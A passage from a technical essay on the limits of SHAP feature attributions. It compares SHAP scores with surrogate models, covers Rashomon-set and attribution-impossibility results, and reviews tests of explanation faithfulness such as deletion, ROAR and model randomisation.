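The function f can still depend on a feature that is "irrelevant" in this sense. At the input (1, 1, 0, 1), changing feature 4 alone changes the output from 1 to 0. The example is therefore consistent with inferring dependence from a non-zero SHAP value, but it shows that the feature with the largest SHAP value can be absent from every minimal explanation of the prediction.

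Similarly, a global score that is twice as large does not mean that the feature changes the output twice as often. Averaged over all 16 inputs, feature 4 scores 0.19 and the others score 0.09 each, but changing any one feature alone flips the output for six of the 16 inputs.

An earlier paper in this series, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), connected relevance to the study of inessential variables in Boolean functions. Huang and Marques-Silva then proved that functions with misleading SHAP scores exist for arbitrarily many features. They also gave lower bounds on the number of such functions, but these are small compared with the number of possible functions. With four features, at least about 250 of the 65,536 possible functions, or 0.4 percent, have an irrelevant feature with a non-zero SHAP value. The true share may be much higher, since they describe their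 bounds as loose.

Later papers trace the problems to the value function rather than Shapley's rule. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes new value functions and a simple change to the SHAP software that fixes some of the problems. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses a value function inspired by Shapley and Shubik's work on voting, in which a coalition either wins or loses. We can apply this idea by giving a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, a set has the value 1 only if it contains features 1, 2 and 3, so each of these features gets a score of ⅓ and feature 4 gets 0.

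*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) formally requires a corrected score to be zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant to the prediction. Such scores suit a user who wants to know what was enough to produce one decision. But a corrected score of zero for one prediction does not show that f never uses the feature, as feature 4 demonstrates.

### How much does an explanation rule out?

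We can also judge an explanation by which models it excludes. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with a class of models that might have produced a prediction. The prediction f(x) excludes every model with a different output at x, and the explanation then excludes any remaining model with a different explanation at x. They call an explanation non-trivial if it excludes at least one model that the prediction alone does not. It is informative if the remaining models are also less complex as a group than those left by the prediction alone, where complexity is measured by how well the group can fit random labels at n random points.

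Günther and colleagues prove that a marginal SHAP explanation is not informative if f could be any decision tree of unlimited depth. The SHAP values at x depend only on the average of f and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x. With continuous features, a random new point almost never shares a value with x. A deep tree can therefore use tiny leaves to fit any labels at the new points and still have the given SHAP values at x.

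The result also holds for sums of single-feature terms when each term is a deep tree. This is surprising because SHAP recovers each term exactly in such models, up to a constant. But it does so only at x, and if a term can jump anywhere, we can't use its value at x to infer its value nearby.

A non-zero SHAP value rules out every model that ignores the feature, so it is non-trivial in Günther and colleagues' sense. It is uninformative only because the deep trees not ruled out can still fit random labels just as well. Günther and colleagues' results also concern the explanation of a single prediction. A global score combines many predictions, but gives only one number per feature.

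SHAP explanations become informative when the class of models is simpler. Günther and colleagues prove this for trees of limited depth, if n is large enough, and for functions that are constant within each cell of a known grid, if the data cover the whole grid. But the explanations are uninformative when the data lie only on the grid's diagonal and the functions average zero, because a function can take values off the diagonal that produce whatever SHAP values are needed.

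Marginal SHAP gives an even stronger guarantee about dependence when f is a sum of single-feature terms. If a feature's SHAP value is zero on all the data, its term must be constant, so f does not depend on that feature anywhere on the extended support. In the running example, shuffling the columns would therefore leave all the marginal scores unchanged. An analyst who can show that a black-box model is close to additive has a much better reason to trust a score near zero.

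### Different models with the same scores

Large SHAP scores can't show what kind of effect a feature has. In the earlier interaction example, X1·X2, each feature has a global SHAP score of 0.5, and a linear surrogate has a fidelity of 0. In the model ½·X1 + ½·X2, both features have the same scores as before, but a linear surrogate fits the model perfectly.

Many models share the same SHAP scores because Shapley values compress so much information. With ten features, the value function for one prediction has 1,024 values, one for each coalition, and SHAP reduces these to ten. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, study how this compression affects rankings. They add players (features, in SHAP) one at a time in order of rank and sum the values of the coalitions formed along the way. The best ranking has the highest sum.

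Li and colleagues prove that, for any game with at least three players, one can change the value function so that the best ranking changes but every Shapley value stays the same. They divide the possible rankings into at least two groups and show that such a change can move the best ranking into any of them. They attribute this to the linearity of Shapley values, since adding any value function whose Shapley values are all zero leaves the scores unchanged. They also give two four-player games for which the Shapley ranking is the best possible, but for the sum of the two games, the Shapley ranking is the worst possible.

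Li and colleagues propose alternatives that give up both linearity and the requirement that the scores add up to the total. Their experiments suggest these methods can produce better rankings by this measure. However, the measure rewards finding players that raise the total early, which differs from finding every feature that f depends on. For example, a feature that always lowers the output belongs at the bottom of such a ranking but can have a high global SHAP score.

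### What the average hides

A feature with a small global SHAP score can still have a large effect on a few people, as in the mortality-risk model mentioned earlier. That could be a reason to keep studying it.

*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) compares the usual mean of absolute SHAP values with three other summaries. The first is the range between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values. The second is the typical range, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile and so leaves out extreme cases. The third is how often a feature is among the top three for an individual prediction.

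Researchers trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked only eighth by mean absolute SHAP value but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain ranked third by the mean, with a score of 0.73 compared with 0.43 for weekly working hours. But capital gain was among the top three features for only 20 percent of people, compared with 34 percent for working hours.

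Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten machine learning developers, all of whom used the mean absolute ranking in their work. Seven of them later examined a model with all four summaries. Most used disagreements between the rankings to find unusual cases or possible bugs, and one noticed patients with implausibly low blood pressure readings. The developers also became less certain about what the model had learned, and some worried about the extra time. The study was too small to show whether the additional rankings lead to more accurate conclusions.

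Averaging absolute values can also make SHAP and a surrogate disagree, even when every effect is linear. Suppose f is the sum of the effects of two independent features. A rare feature is present in 2 percent of people and adds 10 to the output, while a common one is present in 50 percent and adds 0.8. The common feature has a slightly higher global SHAP score, 0.40 against 0.39, but the rare feature contributes 1.96 to the variance of the output and the common one only 0.16. A surrogate limited to one feature would use the rare one, because R squared depends on squared effects, which give more weight to large shifts.

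## Can two models that predict alike depend on different features?

A surrogate is a model, so we can compute SHAP scores for it too. In the running example, the surrogate g = X2 + 0.98·X3 has marginal global SHAP scores of 0.80 for X2, 0.78 for X3 and 0 for X1 and X4. In f, X1 has the highest score and X4 also scores above zero. Both sets of scores are correct. They differ because f and g are different functions, as expected with a fidelity of only 0.20. But even a surrogate that reproduces every output on the data can rely on different features.

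### Fidelity and shared features

In the earlier example of a model that averages two height columns, a surrogate that used only the centimetre column had a fidelity of 1. If we shuffle the inches column, so that each person gets someone else's value, the fidelity drops to 0. The surrogate matched the model only because the two columns always agreed.

Marginal SHAP detects this difference because it evaluates a model on such mixed inputs. Its values depend only on the model's outputs and on the background data, the sample that supplies values for absent features. Two models with the same outputs on the whole extended support therefore have the same marginal SHAP values, even if they work differently internally. If two models have different exact SHAP values with the same background data, their outputs must differ somewhere on the extended support, though perhaps only for inputs that never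 occur.

Fidelity on shuffled data does limit how far the scores can differ. SHAP values are linear in the model, so the difference between a feature's SHAP values in f and in g is its SHAP value in f − g. If we shuffle every column to make the features independent, and measure everything on the shuffled data, then

$$\bigl|I_i(f) - I_i(g)\bigr| \le \sqrt{1 - R^2}\;\cdot\;\mathrm{sd}(f)$$

If a surrogate has a fidelity of 0.99 on shuffled data, each feature's global SHAP score in the surrogate is therefore within 0.1 standard deviations of its score in f. Fidelity on the original data does not limit the difference in this way when features are correlated.

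These results do not hold for every algorithm called SHAP. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) examine path-dependent TreeSHAP, the original version of TreeSHAP. When a feature is absent, this algorithm follows both branches of any split on that feature and weights them by the share of training data in each. Those shares depend on the order of the splits, so two trees that compute the same function can get different feature rankings.

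Suppose a model outputs 1 if two yes/no features are both "yes", and 0 otherwise. Each feature is "yes" in half of the data, and both are "yes" in 40 percent. One tree checks feature 1 first, and another checks feature 2 first. The table shows the SHAP values for an input where both are "yes".

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, feature 1 checked first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
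| Path-dependent, feature 2 checked first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Marginal SHAP, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |

*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two identical functions for which the path-dependent SHAP values of one feature have opposite signs. Anyone who compares the SHAP scores of two tree models should therefore first check that the software computed marginal SHAP for both, with the same background data.

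Engineers often replace a slow simulator with a fast surrogate and then explain the surrogate. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, warn against choosing the surrogate by accuracy alone, because equally accurate surrogates can have different internal logic. They recommend comparing explanations across several surrogates and with the simulator. Other researchers have shown that a high-fidelity surrogate can hide a model's reliance on sensitive features.

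### Models that give the same label

Classifiers can "predict alike" in a much weaker sense, by giving the same label. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five classifiers on each of 24 datasets. Four were tree-based (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest), and the fifth was logistic regression, a linear model. The study used only the test inputs that all five labeled the same way, about 68 percent of the total. On each one, it compared every pair of models' SHAP values by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

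Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35.4 percent had a rank correlation below 0.5, and 18 percent were below 0.3. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. On COMPAS, a dataset used to study predictions of reoffending, XGBoost and logistic regression labelled some of the same defendants high-risk, but XGBoost's main feature for them was prior convictions and logistic regression's was age. Thackshanaramana concludes that explanations depend on the hypothesis class, the family of functions that a type of model can represent.

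The models agreed on labels, though, while SHAP explains the scores behind them. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same label. The models also had to agree only on the input being explained, but a SHAP value depends on averages over many other inputs. On about a third of the test inputs, at least one model gave a different label.

Two models can agree on every label even though their scores depend on different features. Suppose two credit models approve an applicant whenever the score is positive. Model B gives 2 points to applicants who have never defaulted and −2 to the 10 percent who have. Model A does the same, then adds 1.5 points for applicants in the middle half of the age range and subtracts 1.5 for everyone else. Age never changes the sign of the score, so both models approve the same people.

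Yet age has the highest global SHAP value in model A, 1.5 compared with 0.72 for default history, and a value of 0 in model B. As a surrogate for A, model B matches all of A's labels, but its R squared on A's scores is only 0.39 if age and default history are independent. If we applied SHAP to the approvals instead of the scores, the two models would get identical SHAP values, and age would get 0 in both.

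Rank correlation also gives the order of negligible features as much weight as the order of important ones, and one of the datasets has 856 features. Thackshanaramana therefore compared the models' top three features separately. The two models differed on at least one of the three in 77 percent of comparisons, but they had none in common in only 8 percent.

A further experiment was meant to rule out randomness in training as the cause. Two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1, compared with an average of 0.37 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But the study used XGBoost's default settings, which train each tree on all the rows and columns. This leaves the seed nothing to randomise, so the two models were identical.

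The study's theorem is wrong as stated because of a similar problem. According to the theorem, if the process that generated the data contains an interaction, SHAP rankings agree less between a tree-based and a linear model than between two tree-based models, however much data there is. The paper defines a model as a function that outputs 0 or 1. To prove that two tree-based models end up with the same SHAP values, it argues that SHAP values depend only on outputs. The same argument applies to a tree-based and a linear model that give the same labels, so their rankings should agree just as well. The proof gets lower agreement only by using the linear model's score instead of its label, and matching labels hardly constrain that score.

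The theorem also implies that the gap disappears if the data contain no interactions. The credit example contradicts this, because model A is a sum of single-feature terms. A tree-based model could learn model A's age effect, but a linear model could not.

The experiments still support the narrower conclusion that accurate classifiers of different types often have different SHAP rankings. In a further comparison, rankings also often differed between models of the same type. The rank correlation was below 0.5 for 34 percent of neural network pairs, 10 percent of tree-based pairs and 7 percent of linear pairs.

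### The Rashomon set

Statisticians have long known that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains all models in a class F whose loss L, or average error, is within a tolerance ε of the best:

$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

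Here f* is the best model in the class. Members of this set have similar overall accuracy but can err on different inputs, so having similar accuracy is a weaker kind of similarity than high fidelity.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied which random choices in training make neural networks differ. They trained groups of 100 networks that varied only in initial weights, training data order, or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They then used four attribution methods other than SHAP to compare the top features of networks that gave an input the same label.

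On the tabular datasets, networks with different initial weights generally shared the fewest top features. They also tended to form the smallest Rashomon sets, because their accuracy varied more. The size of a Rashomon set is therefore not a reliable guide to how much explanations will vary. On images, the source of randomness made less difference.

Models that predict about equally well can also have the same top feature in most comparisons. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models from six families on each of two datasets and kept those with a mean squared error within 15 percent of the best. That left 16 models for California house prices, all of them boosted trees, and 27 for wine quality. Pairs of these models had different top features by SHAP value in only 10 percent of comparisons for house prices and 12 percent for wine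 quality.

When the two models' top features differed, Spieker and colleagues shifted feature values by a fixed amount to test whether each model was more sensitive to its own top feature. The test failed in 76 percent of cases for house prices and 66 percent for wine, about as often as with random attributions. They suggest that many differences between explanations come from the explanation method rather than the models. But Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values are a poor guide to how a model responds to changes near one input, so this test can fail even when the SHAP values are exact and the models do differ.

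*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. This is a serious limitation for a scientist who wants to learn about the data, but it matters less to someone who wants to know what a particular model depends on, because that model makes the decisions.

### The Attribution Impossibility

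Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking of correlated features can have three desirable properties at once:

- **Faithful:** feature j ranks above feature k whenever j has the higher attribution score in the model.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- **Complete:** for any two features, one ranks above the other, with no ties.

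The Rashomon property is the assumption that, for any two features in a correlated group, each scores higher than the other in at least one model.

To prove this, suppose j scores higher than k under f but lower under f′. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say j. If the ranking is stable, j also comes first for f′. But k scores higher under f′, so the ranking is not faithful to f′. The same argument works if the ranking puts k first.

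When a black-box model and its surrogate rank two features in opposite orders, no complete ranking can be faithful to both. In the running example, f has a higher SHAP score for X1 than for X2, while the reverse is true for g. This disagreement is no reason to doubt either set of scores.

To be "faithful" here, a ranking must match the model's own attribution scores, but those scores need not correctly reflect what the model depends on. A ranking based on conditional SHAP would count as faithful even if it credited a feature the model ignores. The theorem is about differences between models, unlike the earlier worst-case results about what SHAP values can reveal about one fixed model.

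Despite its name, the Rashomon property does not require the models to be equally accurate. Caraker and colleagues justify equal accuracy with a separate argument. Suppose that swapping features j and k would leave the distribution of the data unchanged. If a model relies more on j, swapping those two inputs gives a model that relies more on k and has the same expected loss.

This argument requires two features that play the same role in the data, but they don't have to be correlated. Correlation matters in practice because it lets small random differences in training shift a model's reliance from one feature to the other. In a dataset of Lending Club loans, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age always ranked higher across retrained models because it contributed about three times as much.

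It is unclear how much the effects of two features must differ for retrained models to rank them consistently. Caraker and colleagues varied the effects of two features in artificial data and recorded how often retrained models ranked them differently. At a correlation of 0.9, with effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the rate is 48 percent in one of their tables and zero in another.

They also argue that conditional SHAP does not avoid the problem when features have equal effects and symmetric positions in the causal structure. The exchange argument supports this, but their experiment does not test it because it used the software's interventional mode, which computes marginal SHAP.

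### What the computer has checked

Caraker and colleagues verified their theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The core theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. Their estimates of how unequal the scores of similar features become also require axioms about how training works. Lean confirms that the estimates follow from the axioms, but whether the axioms describe real models is an empirical question.

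For boosted trees, the axioms specify how often the trees split on each feature. They imply that when features in a group have a correlation of ρ, the one the first tree splits on scores 1/(1 − ρ²) times as high as an equally useful one, or about 10 times as high at a correlation of 0.95. In experiments with XGBoost, the ratio of split counts was 2.2 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three. Caraker and colleagues add a correction for this difference and advise treating the formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

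Caraker and colleagues' claim about the lasso is further from how it ordinarily behaves. They assume that it keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, which makes the ratio infinite at any correlation above zero. In the running example, the lasso drops X4 only at a severe penalty. With unlimited data and two features with equal effects, no penalty makes it keep just one, so the ratio is 1. The assumption is more realistic for near-duplicate features in small samples. They did not test this claim in experiments.

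### How often do rankings change after retraining?

Caraker and colleagues estimated how common the problem is by training 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if any two features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value changed order in more than 10 percent of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 percent) were unstable.

The survey did not measure changes in the "most important feature", although the introduction to their paper describes the result that way. One pair of correlated features, possibly minor ones, is enough to make a dataset count as unstable, and a dataset with 100 features can have thousands of such pairs. The rate of instability was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for larger ones. Some of this increase would occur simply because there are more pairs to check.

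Training settings also affect how much the rankings vary. Each tree in the survey used a random 80 percent of the rows and columns. When Caraker and colleagues turned off this sampling on a breast cancer dataset, all 50 models gave identical rankings. The rankings differed again when they kept the seed fixed and changed which rows the models were trained on, so the variation does not come only from XGBoost's random seed.

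Some of the changes may come from the SHAP algorithm. Caraker and colleagues' sample code calls TreeSHAP without background data, so the software uses the path-dependent version. As the two-tree example showed, that version can reverse a ranking even when the function stays the same. Repeating the survey with marginal SHAP would show how much of the 68 percent is due to real differences between models.

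### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains several models and averages each feature's global SHAP score across them. Two features that play the same role in the data have the same expected average, so the method should report a tie.

With a limited number of models, the averages will rarely be exactly equal, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring ties. For M models, let $\bar\Delta$ be the average difference between two features' scores and s its standard deviation across models. The test statistic is

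$$Z = \frac{\bar\Delta}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

If Z is between −1.96 and 1.96, the features count as tied, which means these models were not enough to separate them. The features might still differ slightly in importance.

On artificial data, averaging over 25 models reduced how often correlated features changed order from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent, but some real cases need many more models. In the breast cancer data, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" both measure the size of the largest cell nuclei and have a correlation of 0.98. Their average scores were 0.94 and 0.90, and single models often disagreed about which was higher. By Caraker and colleagues' formula, getting the order right 95 percent of the time would take about 120 models.

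Averaging scores across training runs shows which features models trained in this way tend to use, but not which features the deployed model uses. In the example of the machine with two thermometers, suppose that half of all training runs produce a model that uses only the first thermometer, and the other half produce one that uses only the second. The average score is then the same for both thermometers. But if the deployed model uses only the first, a fault in that thermometer could ruin its predictions, while a fault in the second would not affect them. The deployed model's own SHAP scores would have shown the engineers which thermometer to protect.

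DASH's average scores might not describe the ensemble, the model formed by averaging all the models' predictions. Let X1 and X2 be near-duplicate features that each follow the standard normal distribution, and suppose that training produces 2·X1 − X2 half the time and 2·X2 − X1 the other half. Both models give nearly the same outputs on real data. Each feature's global SHAP score is 1.6 in one model and 0.8 in the other, so its average is 1.2. But the ensemble is ½·X1 + ½·X2, in which each feature scores only 0.4. DASH's average is higher because it drops the signs before averaging the scores, so opposite effects don't cancel as they do in the ensemble.

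Caraker and colleagues accept that their theorem does not apply to a single deployed model, whose ranking is fixed and reproducible. For debugging such a model, they suggest reporting its SHAP scores with a warning that the scores might change after retraining. But they also claim that checking a single model for reliance on a proxy for a protected characteristic is a coin flip when another feature is closely correlated with the proxy and about equally important. That randomness comes from training, so auditors who compute exact marginal SHAP scores for a bank's deployed model with the same background data will all get the same results.

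The same distinction matters when a lender explains a refusal. In a simulation with 25 XGBoost models and five correlated types of income, the main reason for rejection depended on the model for 43 percent of 6,602 rejected applicants. Averaging the explanations across models gave each applicant a stable reason, but that reason can be a type of income that had little influence on the model that rejected them.

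## How can one find out which explanation is right?

When a feature with a large SHAP score is missing from a surrogate, an analyst can usually find the cause with a few more calculations and queries to the model.

### Checking that the explanations are comparable

Both explanations should describe the same output on the same data. For a classifier, SHAP software often explains the log-odds, while the surrogate may approximate the probability. A feature that raises the log-odds from 4 to 6 raises the probability only from 98.2 to 99.8 percent, so it can have a large SHAP value but barely improve the surrogate's fit.

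In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey write that a disagreement between two attribution methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a target, meaning the same value function, reference data and way of perturbing inputs. Before reporting a disagreement, they say, researchers should check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, compare the value functions and reference data, and measure each method's approximation error. Their ten-item reporting checklist includes these details, along with random seeds and the results of at least one faithfulness test.

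By this rule, SHAP scores and a sparse linear surrogate cannot truly disagree, because they measure different things. That is a good reason not to call either one wrong, but the difference can still be informative. If f were linear and its features independent, every feature with a SHAP score above zero would have a nonzero coefficient in a full linear surrogate. In the running example, X1 has a high score but a coefficient of zero, so at least one of those conditions must fail.

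Even rounding a feature can change its score. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before passing it to the model, and explained predictions for 120 people with Kernel SHAP and LIME. Patel also reran both methods with nothing changed to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

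All six ways of rounding changed the SHAP value for age more than rerunning SHAP did, with the median ratio of the two changes ranging from 2.4 to 59. Only two changed LIME's score for age more than rerunning LIME did. Patel used the same random samples before and after rounding but different ones for the reruns, so LIME's smaller changes may still be real, but an analyst who ran LIME once on each version could not distinguish them from noise. The local R squared of LIME's surrogates stayed almost constant, so it did not reveal that the attributions had changed.

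### Running the checks on the example

The running example is f = 2(X1² − 1) + X2 + 0.6·X3 + 0.4·X4, and its two-feature linear surrogate omits X1 and X4. Both explanations use the same outputs and distribution, so they pass the first check.

The next step is to measure the surrogate's fidelity on inputs that the analyst did not use to fit it. Here the fidelity is only 0.20, so the surrogate's omission of a feature is very weak evidence about f.

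The analyst then adds the square of each feature to the candidates so that the surrogate can fit curves. Forward selection now picks X1² first, which alone gives a fidelity of 0.80. Adding X2 and then X3 raises the fidelity to 0.998. X1 was missing only because a straight line could not represent its effect. Adding products of pairs of features does not improve the fidelity, so there is no sign of pairwise interactions.

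The surrogate with curves still omits X4. If the features were independent, the earlier limit on an omitted feature's SHAP score would be 0.125 for this surrogate, but X4 scores 0.32. So if the scores are exact, some features must be correlated, which likely explains why X4 is missing.

Computing SHAP scores for the surrogates themselves shows where the credit for X4 went:

| Feature or group | SHAP score in f | In the linear surrogate | In the surrogate with curves |
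|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.94 | 0 | 1.94 |
| X2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| X3 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| X4 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| X3 and X4 as a group | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Both surrogates give the group almost the right score but assign all of it to X3. Shuffling each column separately shows that they use X3 in place of X4. The share of variance that the surrogate with curves fails to explain rises from 0.16 percent to 3.2 percent, because X3 no longer carries information about X4.

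Some researchers already require more of a surrogate than a good fit. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) looks for simple rules that reproduce the predictions of large models for tabular data. A rule must match the model's probabilities, accuracy and individual labels on held-out data. It must also continue to match after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the model the rule names.

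### Changing one feature at a time

To test whether f uses X4, the analyst can raise X4 by one unit, hold the other features fixed, and query f again. The output rises by 0.4 at every input.

But a one-unit change in X4 with X3 held fixed is rare in the data. Among inputs with the same X3, the standard deviation of X4 is √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.31, so one unit is about 3.2 standard deviations. Only about 1 input in 700 has an X4 that far from the average for its X3. A more typical change of 0.31 moves the output by 0.125, or 4 percent of the output's standard deviation. SHAP correctly shows that f uses X4, although X4 adds little to X3 on realistic inputs, as the surrogate indicates.

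*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* includes this concern in its definition of faithfulness, which requires an attribution to predict the effects of interventions of a kind that the model's training covered. The one-unit test of X4 might not count under that definition, but it does if X4 comes from a sensor that could fail, as in the thermometer example.

A single query can also miss a real effect. Changing X1 from −1 to 1 leaves f unchanged, but changing it from 0 to 1 raises f by 2. The analyst should therefore try several values of the feature at many inputs. If none of 300 randomly chosen changes affects f, we can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such changes would.

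Changing one feature at a time can also miss an effect that either of two conditions can trigger. Suppose a lender's model adds a penalty if an applicant has either a missed payment or a very high debt. If an applicant has both, changing only one of them leaves the penalty in place. The analyst has to remove the missed payment and lower the debt to see the penalty disappear.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this kind of test. A language model uses SHAP values and other evidence to draft an explanation of another model, then splits the draft into separate claims. It tests doubtful claims by editing the input and running the explained model again, then removes or rewrites the claims that fail.

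The system was tested on three models that play Crafter, an open-world game. To score an explanation, an evaluator used it to predict what the game-playing model would do in edited situations. These predictions were correct 46 percent of the time with claim testing and 17 percent without it. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft, without running any tests, gave 18 percent. The best alternative, a dashboard of outputs from explanation tools, gave 20 percent.

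The scoring favors this system, because the system edits inputs and reruns the model, as the claim tests do. The evaluator also derived different predictions from each explanation, so some explanations may have faced easier tests. Still, reflection alone failed, which suggests that the improvement came from querying the model.

The last check is to retrain the model with different random seeds. In the running example, a model with coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7 for X3 and X4 would give outputs that typically differ from those of f by only about 0.1, so retraining could easily produce it. That would be a reason not to treat the order of X3 and X4 as a fact about the data.

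### Tests that remove features

Researchers have also developed general tests that score how faithful an explanation is. Many involve removing features and measuring how the output changes. In the deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018 for images, the analyst removes features in order from the highest attribution to the lowest. The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred input and restores features in the same order. If the explanation is good, the output should fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion.

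The results depend on what replaces a removed feature. In the running example, one input has an X1 of 0, and the SHAP value of X1 for that input is −2, a large contribution. If the test replaces X1 with its mean, which is also 0, the output doesn't change and X1 looks irrelevant. If the test uses random values from the data instead, the output rises by 2 on average. For this reason, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still uses deletion and insertion curves but runs them with two choices of replacement.

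Removal can also create inputs unlike any in the training data, so the output may fall because the input is strange rather than because the feature is important. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain), which removes the features with the highest attributions from the whole dataset, trains a new model on the rest, and measures how much accuracy falls.

However, retraining tests what information the features carry rather than what a particular model uses, as it does in LOCO. Suppose f = 3·A + B, where A and B are independent standard normal features, and the data also contain an exact copy of A that f does not use. The table shows what happens when we remove the two highest-scoring features and retrain a model to reproduce f.

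| Version of SHAP | Score of A | Score of the copy | Score of B | Removed | Variance the new model explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2.39 | 0 | 0.80 | A and B | 90% |
| Conditional | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.80 | A and the copy | 10% |

ROAR rewards the larger loss of accuracy, so it prefers the conditional scores, even though they credit a feature that f ignores.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

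In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues introduced two scores for the set of words that an explanation of a text classifier marks as important. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when we delete those words, and a larger fall is better. Sufficiency is the fall when we keep only those words, and a smaller fall is better.

The two scores can rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to its confidence if a text contains word A or word B, and 0.4 if it contains word C. For a text with all three words, the confidence is 0.9. We compare an explanation that marks only A with one that marks only C.

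| Marked word | Fall when deleted (higher is better) | Fall when kept alone (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency give different results here, but both accurately describe the model. Comprehensiveness favours C because the model can use B when A is missing, while sufficiency favours A because A alone supports more of the model's confidence.

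*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still applies these scores to LIME and Kernel SHAP, removing or keeping the top 10 to 50 percent of the words or word pieces. It uses them because they take little compute and because a 2022 comparison by Chan and colleagues found them better than four other measures at identifying faithful explanations. That comparison measured how often each score rated an explanation above a random one. A random explanation is easy to beat, so beating one doesn't show which of two plausible explanations is better.

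### Comparisons with random models

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and explains the network again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two popular methods for explaining image classifiers, failed the check. Passing is a minimum requirement, since a method can react to every change in the model and still describe it wrongly.

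The result of a randomisation test can depend on how the analyst measures similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested the built-in explanation maps of an image classifier. The most important tenth of the image regions before and after randomisation overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would suggest that they had clearly failed the test. Cosine similarity is unreliable here because smooth maps with no negative values point in similar directions even when their peaks are in different places.

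*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found the same kind of conflict for an attribution method called SplitLRP. When the researchers randomised the last three layers of an image network, the rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed at about 1.00, while their structural similarity fell to around 0.5.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, uncorrected for the many tests, found apparent responses to the people's emotions. The paper warns that many methods for explaining neural networks similarly produce plausible results for networks with random weights.

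To guard against this, it proposes a significance test. The analyst applies the same method to B randomised networks and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

The researchers tried this on BERT, a language model, using probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of the trained model detected the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. A probe can evidently learn a lot from the words themselves, even after a random network has processed them.

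The test needs care when the method is SHAP, because a random network still depends on its inputs, so a large SHAP score for one of them can be correct. The paper suggests scoring an attribution method by how well it predicts the effects of interventions. Accurate SHAP values might do this equally well for the trained and the random networks, and the test would then give a high p-value despite their accuracy. Random networks are a good control for claims about what training produced, but not for the claim that a particular f uses a particular feature.

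### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers use metamorphic testing when they don't know a program's correct output but do know how its outputs should relate to one another. Spieker and colleagues used it in their study of near-equivalent models. Besides the relation described in the previous section, they checked four others on 50 test inputs per dataset, again by shifting feature values. The table shows how often SHAP violated these four.

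| Expected relation | House prices | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top-ranked feature moves the output more than shifting the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 26% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both outputs in the same direction | 1% | 14% |
| Shifting a feature with almost no attribution has almost no effect | 33% | 28% |
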